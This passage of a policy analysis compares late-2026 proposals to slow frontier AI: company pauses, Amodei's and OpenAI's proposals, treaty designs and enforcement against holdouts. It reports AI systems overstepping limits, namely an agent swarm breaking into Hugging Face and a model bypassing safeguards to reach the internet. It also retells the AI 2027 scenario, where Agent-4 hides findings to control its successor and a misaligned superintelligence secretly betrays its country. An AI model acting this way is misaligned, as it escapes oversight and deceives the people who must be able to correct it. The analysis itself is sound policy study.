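To limit abuse of their agreement, Scher and colleagues would leave chips in private hands and forbid inspectors to take data away from a training site. The Director-General could serve at most eight years, and the council could dismiss them at any time. The technical body would also have no intelligence service of its own.

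It could, however, require equipment that lets the Executive Council switch off chips remotely when nobody can verify how the chips are being used. With a council of two, the US and China would together have that power over declared AI data centres in every member state. Their vetoes protect only those two countries, from each other and from the technical body.

*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an even stronger body, an international organisation that would hold most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities and could cut off anyone's access. Member states could stop the organisation by using off-switches collectively or, in extreme cases, by acting alone. This guards against the organisation becoming tyrannical, but it also lets several governments shut down important infrastructure, so a false alarm could be very damaging.

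Plan A tries to avoid a powerful agency by relying on open research and on competition among companies in many countries. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that inspectors' equipment would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. The scenario includes a privacy rule under which providers keep no record of what customers type. According to the critique, the scenario limits fully private use to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows another 100 million with only probabilistic protection, while up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. The plan would also ban further advanced open models, which people could otherwise run on their own machines.

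The author who replied said Plan A would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open models. The author also thought surveillance would be even worse if the race continued, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Another participant expected companies in different countries to compete for customers by proving they didn't spy on them. The critic doubted that the US, China or the EU cared enough about privacy for this to happen. Since the author thinks the plan would work without the worst of these restrictions, there seems little reason to keep them.

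A participant raised a harder objection, arguing that any plan for spreading power could be changed slightly to give more of it to the governments carrying it out, and that those governments could agree to adopt the changed version instead. One author answered that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than a single dictator. This answer depends on the smaller democracies having a real say, which the participant doubts because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

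## What companies have done and proposed without a treaty

A company can slow its own work without an agency or a treaty, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. Their leaders also proposed ways to slow the whole industry. These steps and proposals are much milder than most of the independent plans, but they include the only slowdowns anyone has carried out.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered training aimed at deployment, so other training could presumably continue. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

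OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, Business Standard reported. OpenAI stopped the training run involved. It said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That wording exempted weaker models and probably let the strongest ones keep answering questions that needed no outside tools. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI halted the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

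It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 30 November the company published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, mention the pause and its "real competitive cost" but don't say whether work has resumed. Without an end date, outsiders can't tell how much the pause slowed the company down.

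### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His main reasons, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), were to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

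According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes they will make up for some of the lost time.

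Six weeks is short compared with the pauses in the independent plans. Plan A's initial pause in training lasts about six months, and Buterin's soft pause lasts at least a year. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. Six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead over China. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now brings as much progress as 12 weeks did then.

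Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides for itself which work qualifies. The exemption is sensible, but its boundary is hard to draw because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research.

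Amodei compares a waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which slow the chain reaction. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

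Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would postpone it by 189 days, but the two published results suggest the delay would grow more slowly. Amodei hopes pacing will gain "an extra year or two", so most of that time would have to come from his other measures.

### Amodei's proposals for the industry

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in September, when he used the same phrase for his own proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Amodei compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can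 deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time.

He gives two reasons for urgency: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack showed that agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

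Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

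His second essay turns to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law, which UA.News describes in some detail:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for the risk of losing control. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.
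3. Evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do at some banks.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption.
5. The law would slow progress at the frontier, either by limiting the compute that companies spend on raising capabilities or by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

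Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on compute and would let an agency set them. He would also let states pass stricter laws and hold companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. He wants tighter controls on exports to China so that American companies have a large enough lead to develop their models more carefully, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains.

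He still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, "we would stop". That promise includes no threshold that a regulator or a rival could check.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman would limit how much more intelligent than people an AI may be. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned superintelligence if nobody understood its decisions. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what the model is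 doing.

They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ average probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will publish its own perplexity results despite their commercial value, and calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the actual next tokens in a text. If that mean is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, and better models score lower.

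Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous skills to test for. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Much like a compute cap, it can also miss gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit is about how far a model exceeds human intelligence, which perplexity doesn't show. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, and would probably have to rely mainly on those. Altman calls the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

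### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

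None of these terms limits what a company may train or how quickly. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It might still be useful, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could later help enforce a law.

### Compared with the independent plans

| Measure | What is restricted | How long | Who checks | If a company doesn't comply |
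|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Work on its most capable models | No end date given | OpenAI | No penalty |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and possibly its evaluators | No penalty |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capabilities research with a new frontier model | 14 days for each model | Anthropic, and possibly its evaluators | No penalty |
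| Amodei's proposed law | Dangerous models, and capabilities research with new ones | Until safeguards are adequate, and 60–90 days for research | Agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | A regulator can block the model |
| OpenAI's proposed limit | AI too far above human intelligence | Until safeguards are adequate for the next threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Until developers can build superintelligence safely | American and Chinese inspectors | Extra monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions |

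Amodei's law is close to a national version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, since both let development continue unless an authority finds the risk unacceptable. His waiting period restricts the same activity as *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AIs that improve other AIs, but only for a few months at a time. OpenAI's limit is similar to Plan A's capability ceiling but considerably looser, because Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts until alignment is solved, while Altman and Brockman would let a developer go beyond that level if its safeguards were good enough.

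The companies' own steps are weakest on verification. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and argues that no outsider can audit the delay. The second claim is slightly overstated, because METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. Evaluators with an employee's access could see when pre-training starts and whether researchers were using a new model during its first 14 days, though Anthropic would still decide when the model was safe enough to train.

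### Commercial interest and the cost of acting alone

Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, raising about $81 billion. Alberto had already found readers who took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. The share price rose 15.9% on the day the second essay appeared. But as Tech Trenches acknowledges, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

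Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so it was hardly new information, and that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule in November. But Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The delay was therefore probably real, and Anthropic probably believed that such measures could slow it down.

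Others suspect the company of wanting rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, because companies usually shape regulation to their advantage slowly and in private, while this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbies for weak rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that he criticised a draft bill the company's lobbyists promoted in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Yet in its June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal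 law was at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Tabarrok's reassurance doesn't cover the draft bill, because the public learned of it through a leak. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft.

Some critics object to the proposals whatever the motive behind them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's essay would keep AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He seems right about the waiting period, but an agency that could block training might slow progress a great deal if it set low thresholds. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any agency could set thresholds well, since nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval. Their objection applies to OpenAI's thresholds too.

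Landymore mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI when he runs one of the companies setting that speed. Altman and Brockman reply that they have to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that a company falls behind if it is more careful than its rivals. Amodei adds that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, so only a law can make every company comply.

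This is a good argument for a law, but it also gives every company an excuse to do little until one passes. The pauses weaken that excuse, because both companies gave up some time while their rivals were free to continue. To test how serious Anthropic is, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that the company say publicly whether it supports it. He predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills in practice, though he says he would love to be wrong.

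## National law first or treaty first

A national law binds only the companies within that country's reach, so every plan for a long halt eventually needs an international agreement. The plans differ on what governments should do in the meantime. A country may fall behind its rivals if it stops alone, but if it waits for the rest of the world, it may act too late to prevent most of the harm.

### PauseAI's global treaty

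PauseAI makes the treaty its main goal because it doesn't expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue. It also wants individual countries to pause before any treaty exists, and it names California because nearly all the leading AI companies are American.

The two demands are compatible if a national pause is short. A country could pause first and spend the following months bringing others to a summit. But PauseAI doesn't say how long that country should keep its pause if the summit fails. PauseAI also suggests two national measures that would slow AI without a formal pause: banning training on copyrighted material, and holding developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models.

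PauseAI's call for every UN member to sign the treaty is harder to defend. Taken literally, it lets any one of 193 states, including North Korea, keep the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar flaw: it opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the US and China, never have. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any states. It took effect in 1997 and now covers nearly the whole world. If PauseAI wants a process that no single country can veto, it should treat universal membership as a goal and let the treaty take effect without it. The US and China would each still have a veto in practice, because a treaty without either would achieve little.

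The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also starts with an agreement, but the pause would come only once AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable (Otto, 2025, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Governments could therefore sign while a pause still seemed remote. But this would postpone the real argument over whether to stop until their companies had more to lose.

### ControlAI's national laws

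*A Narrow Path* puts national laws before international institutions, but its first phase depends on other countries more than this order suggests. National laws could keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years only if every country capable of building it passed such a law.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes how campaigners could get such laws passed. They would draft the policies, then brief everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask them to take a position. Anyone can follow the plan independently. The laws would prohibit superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, and would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Countries that had passed these laws would then press others to agree a treaty.

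ControlAI has drafted bills for the UK and the US, and it tested its approach by briefing British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than a third of those briefed, over 20 lawmakers from several parties, publicly supported its campaign.

This is a good result for a small organisation, but going by these figures it had briefed only about 60 of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses of Parliament. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more receptive than their colleagues. Supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a bill that might drive an employer abroad. A British law would matter mainly as an example to other countries, because the UK's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company that could train its models elsewhere.

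### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. MIRI's drafters therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that covers everyone else. They sketch one way of getting there, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

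1. **Foundations.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. **Communication.** Senior officials get secure channels to one another. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware runs them and where their data centres are, but not the model weights or algorithms. They also announce large training runs in advance.
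3. **Commitments.** The two governments negotiate the training ban, the controls on chips and the limits on research. They test ways of verifying how chips are used, and other countries begin to make commitments.
4. **Agreement.** The full agreement takes effect.
5. **Preparation.** Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for economic disruption, misuse and concentrated power.
6. **Superintelligence.** The world puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

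The early stages let each government find out, at little risk, whether the other keeps its word. But nothing limits training until the fourth stage, and the scenario has no dates. If the two governments started in January 2027 and each of the first three stages took a year, the halt would begin in 2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. The governments might get through the first three stages in a few months if they were frightened, but the scenario doesn't explain what would frighten them.

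MIRI asks little of American law in the meantime. It wants the government to set up a team to assess AI models, get companies to inform officials of major advances, and put a body led by the White House in charge of strategy. None of these measures would slow a company down, which fits MIRI's view that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months.

### An election and then a deal in *AI 2040*

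In *AI 2040*, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this and other modest reforms do some good but leave the companies racing. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, partly because AI companies may be spending more on data centres than the US spends on its military. The unspecified winner carries out the policy they campaigned on, which under Plan A is a deal with China in 2029.

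In *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries stop training before they negotiate the detailed rules, which reverses the usual order of a treaty. That is a sensible precaution, because neither side can then get ahead by dragging out the talks.

The president's part seems less realistic. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts hear claims about property and constitutional rights. States influence where companies can build and get electricity. A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

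A president could avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment with no legal force, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but a successor could easily abandon it. A law passed before the 2028 election could give the incoming president authority to inspect data centres and stop training runs, along with an agency that already knew how to do so. A president who took office in January 2029 without either would have less than a year to get both and reach a deal with China.

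Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China, and that he would now include more serious domestic regulation.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a company slows down first, and the US government then gathers computing power into one project. The US makes a deal with China only after both countries have superintelligence.

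In October 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain leads the world with an AI called Agent-4, which does most of the company's research. Staff have found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. At first the company leaves Agent-4 running but locks the memory its half a million copies share, so the copies have to message one another in English, which people can read.

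OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to interpret the internals of AI models and hid this because it planned to use the knowledge to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

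The company then trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so it has little chance to plot.

By November OpenBrain's lead is shrinking. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the most advanced projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This works only because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue in return for a place in the merged project.

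In December the Chinese company DeepCent catches up. China has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and fears that the US will build an insurmountable lead, so it asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an inspectorate like the IAEA. Neither government acts, because neither wants to appear to give in or trusts the technology for checking on the other.

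OpenBrain uses what it has learned to train Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. By February 2028 its successor outperforms top human experts at nearly everything and offers the president a choice of strategies, including a deal. The president decides to try to win. In April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and some of the company's alignment researchers beg for more time.

The AIs make the deal in July. DeepCent's superintelligence is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. The two AIs write a public peace treaty that conceals their bargain. Both countries then begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only an AI designed to enforce the treaty. About two years later, Chinese AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party.

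This hardly counts as a slowdown, because OpenBrain goes from the committee's vote to superintelligence in about six months. But the story shows how badly a government can use its domestic powers if it starts using them late. The president concentrates AI in one project overseen by a small committee, when the same authority could have put all the companies under one set of limits.

In both endings of AI 2027, China asks for a slowdown and the US refuses. In the race ending, China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" AI 2027, published in 2025, evidently assumes that the leading country would be harder to persuade than the one behind. It is only a story, but it suggests that getting American politicians to accept limits may be the hard part, whether a law or a treaty comes first.

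| Plan | First step | Next step | When training is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | National pauses where possible | Summit and global treaty | At once in countries that act alone, then worldwide |
| Conditional Treaty | Treaty | Audits by safety institutes | When the institutes find the risk unacceptable |
| ControlAI | National laws | International treaty | As each country passes its law |
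| MIRI's scenario | US–China declaration | Disclosures, then negotiation | At the fourth of six stages |
| *AI 2040* | Transparency law in 2027 | Election in 2028 | With the 2029 deal |
| Kokotajlo's later view | Stricter American regulation | Invitation to China | Before any deal |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | One company retreats to a safer model | The government concentrates computing power | No lasting restriction |

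### What a country loses by going first

A national law can address competition among a country's own AI companies, but not competition with companies abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies want government-backed rules because no single company can credibly slow down on its own. They want a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. An American law could do that for most of the world's frontier developers, which is a strong argument for passing one, but it would leave Chinese companies free to continue.

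Kokotajlo thinks slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress draws largely on American progress. There is some evidence for this in *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, which reports that the Trump administration has denounced China for reverse engineering American models. But a rival government's accusation doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

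Even if Kokotajlo is right, copying doesn't help the US as much as it might seem, since it gives a follower the most help while it is behind. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could continue to learn from the models and methods that already existed. They would slow down only after they had caught up. Suppose that they start six months behind, catch up at their normal pace, and then lose the share *p* of their progress that used to come from American work. After *t* months, where *t* is at least six, their lead would be

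(*t* − 6) × (1 − *p*) months of progress at the normal pace.

| Share of Chinese progress that draws on American work | China's lead after one year | China's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 18 months |
| Half | 3 months | 9 months |
| Three-quarters | 6 weeks | 4.5 months |

On these assumptions, China takes the lead after six months even if most of its progress comes from copying, but its lead then grows slowly. This gives the US longer to negotiate before it has to choose between resuming development and falling far behind. If American companies slowed to half speed instead of stopping, China would take a year to catch up.

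There is also evidence against Kokotajlo's claim. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, cites DeepSeek-V3 as a case where brilliant researchers made up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek publishes its models and describes its methods, so US developers learn from it too. In the scenario, China has stolen an earlier OpenBrain model and many of the company's secrets, but it keeps advancing after OpenBrain retreats and catches up within two or three months.

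Copying should matter even less once AIs do most of the research, because a country with capable AI researchers and enough chips doesn't need to take its ideas from a rival. The number of chips would then matter most, and Fithian estimates that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. China's shortage of chips is therefore a better reason than its copying to think that the US could safely go first. That reason would be weaker if the US relaxed its export controls or failed to stop smuggling.

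### Whether acting first helps to get a deal

Kokotajlo also gave Lawfare a political reason for regulating first. He said that China would be more likely to agree to rules if the US were already following a good version of them, and that many Americans want regulation whatever China does. He considers this more realistic than the position of people hostile to China, who say that the US should do nothing until China regulates too.

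Americans have good reasons to want a national law. In interview excerpts published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo points out that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. A law that kept a president or a company's chief executive from controlling a superintelligence would therefore protect Americans even if China never signed a treaty.

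Some past agreements support his view. In 1978 the US banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Nine years later it helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals worldwide. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Acting first may help get a signature, but without inspections a country can't tell whether the other side is complying.

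Acting first can also weaken a country's bargaining position. If American companies have already stopped, China gains less by agreeing to stop too, and may prefer to use the time to catch up. Congress could reduce this problem by making a halt temporary and extending it only if China adopted similar limits. The inspections and reporting rules could be permanent, because the US would need them whatever China did. This would make the American offer believable while leaving the US something to bargain with.

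By enforcing a domestic law, American officials would also learn which chips are hard to trace, how companies exploit its definitions, and whether inspectors can tell inference from training. It would be better to discover such problems under a law that Congress can amend than under a treaty that needs China's consent to change.

### How long each route takes

Arms control treaties have taken from about two years to well over a decade to negotiate and bring into force. The US and Russia began negotiating New START in 2009, and it took effect in February 2011, but they had decades of practice and an earlier treaty to work from. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than ten years to negotiate and entered into force four years after states began signing it. An AI treaty would have only two main parties at first, which should help, but almost everything in it would be new.

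National law isn't always faster than a treaty. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its requirements taking effect later. Congress can move much faster in an emergency, though it then tends to give the executive broad powers with few checks. A campaign for national laws in many countries, like ControlAI's, could take at least as long as a treaty.

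Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the US and China could start without the futuristic equipment that sceptics say a deal would need to be cheat-proof. They propose giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would work whether a national law or a treaty came first, because auditors who had learned the work under an American law could later do it under a treaty. However, the plan depends on China admitting outsiders to its companies, and auditors inside known companies would be unlikely to find a secret project elsewhere.

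A treaty-first plan leaves almost no room for delay if AI advances as quickly as Larsen and Kokotajlo expect. Lawfare's interview gives Larsen's median date for superintelligence as 2030, and Kokotajlo expects it sooner. The deal in *AI 2040* would then come only about a year before the disaster it is meant to prevent. On Kokotajlo's estimate, the deal would probably come after AI research had been fully automated. His change of mind therefore fits his forecasts better than the scenario does.

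Starting on national law and a treaty at the same time seems best. The US could pass a law providing for inspections and the power to stop dangerous training, while its diplomats worked on a treaty that used the same definitions. Waiting for a treaty before regulating would be justified only if even a short American pause let China reach a decisive capability first, and China's shortage of chips makes that unlikely at present.

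### The position in December 2026

The US and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which puts them roughly in MIRI's first stage. Neither has agreed to limit training. President Trump opposes binding limits, and the White House Accord he signed with six companies is voluntary.

*AI 2040* has Congress pass its transparency law in 2027, and a new Congress takes office that January. A similar law seems possible, since it would go only somewhat further than the controls and audits that companies accepted in the accord. A law that could stop training would be much harder to pass. If Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, vetoed it, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Amodei's proposed law and ControlAI's American bill face the same obstacle.

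California could act without the president, as PauseAI suggests, and it has direct authority over several of the leading companies. But companies could train their models in other states, and Congress could override a state law. A state would do better to regulate the companies that do business there than the data centres within its borders.

Choussat and Khoja report that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter on pacing the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. A government can begin this preparation before it decides whether to slow AI development.

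The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made 23 recommendations about automated AI research. It favours near-term policies that concentrate on serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and remain useful even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. It also wants automated research to be "paced", but adds that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Someone who wants a halt would find that far too weak. IFP's criteria for near-term policies are still helpful because they identify steps that people can support without agreeing about superintelligence.

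Several steps that Scher and colleagues recommend taking now appear to meet those criteria. The US could begin tracking AI chips, which would help it enforce its export controls in any case. It could also fund trials of verification, set up hotlines with Chinese officials, and work with China on standards for testing whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues also warn governments against building secret data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

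Kokotajlo's list in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a measure that would slow companies directly. Governments could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. For a company that now uses half for research, the rule would cut research computing by 60%. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would slow by about 37%. If the company's total computing power doubled every six months, research would return to its original pace after about eight months, though it would still be slower than without the rule. Inspectors would also have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, which is good practice for monitoring a halt.

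All these preparations could be complete before the next president takes office, and most don't need a new law. But Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research also falls before then. If he is right, the decision about a halt will probably fall to Trump, and a plan that relies on the 2028 election to change American policy will start too late.

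## States and others who refuse to join, cheat or leave

An agreement between the US and China would leave nearly 200 other governments free to refuse it, and either superpower could still cheat or leave. The coalition's options depend on who refuses. A government can raid a company on its own territory or withhold chips from a small country, but it can do far less against a state with nuclear weapons. MIRI has written the most detailed rules for these cases. Plan A relies more on rewards. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign its treaty but doesn't say what would happen to a state that refused, cheated or left.

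### MIRI's sequence, from benefits to force

Scher and colleagues would let only members own large numbers of AI chips. Members could keep their data centres, run existing models and buy more chips, with approval as the default. Under Article I, "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". The drafters also count it as a benefit that members could make and own chips without other states taking action against them, which a government outside the coalition might reasonably call a threat.

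The coalition would then, by default, deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. It would also control ordinary processors made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes those in nearly every current phone and laptop. Members could sell these to non-members only with the technical body's authorisation, so the coalition could put pressure on a country's whole economy.

At first, outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states and use existing models over the internet. The draft suggests cutting off that access too if necessary. It would be better to leave it open as long as possible, since a government that can rent computing power has less reason to build its own.

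American export controls give some idea of how well denial works. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale copying from American models. Those are big exceptions, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories it describes. But few other potential holdouts have a chip industry of their own or a large stock of chips, as China does.

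Members have only a limited duty to help. Each one "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" against development in non-member states, so a member could stay out of a confrontation as long as it didn't get in the way. If somebody tries to build superintelligence despite the controls, Article XII sets out what members may do:

1. Except in an emergency, they start with trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
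2. If that fails, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate". These include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".
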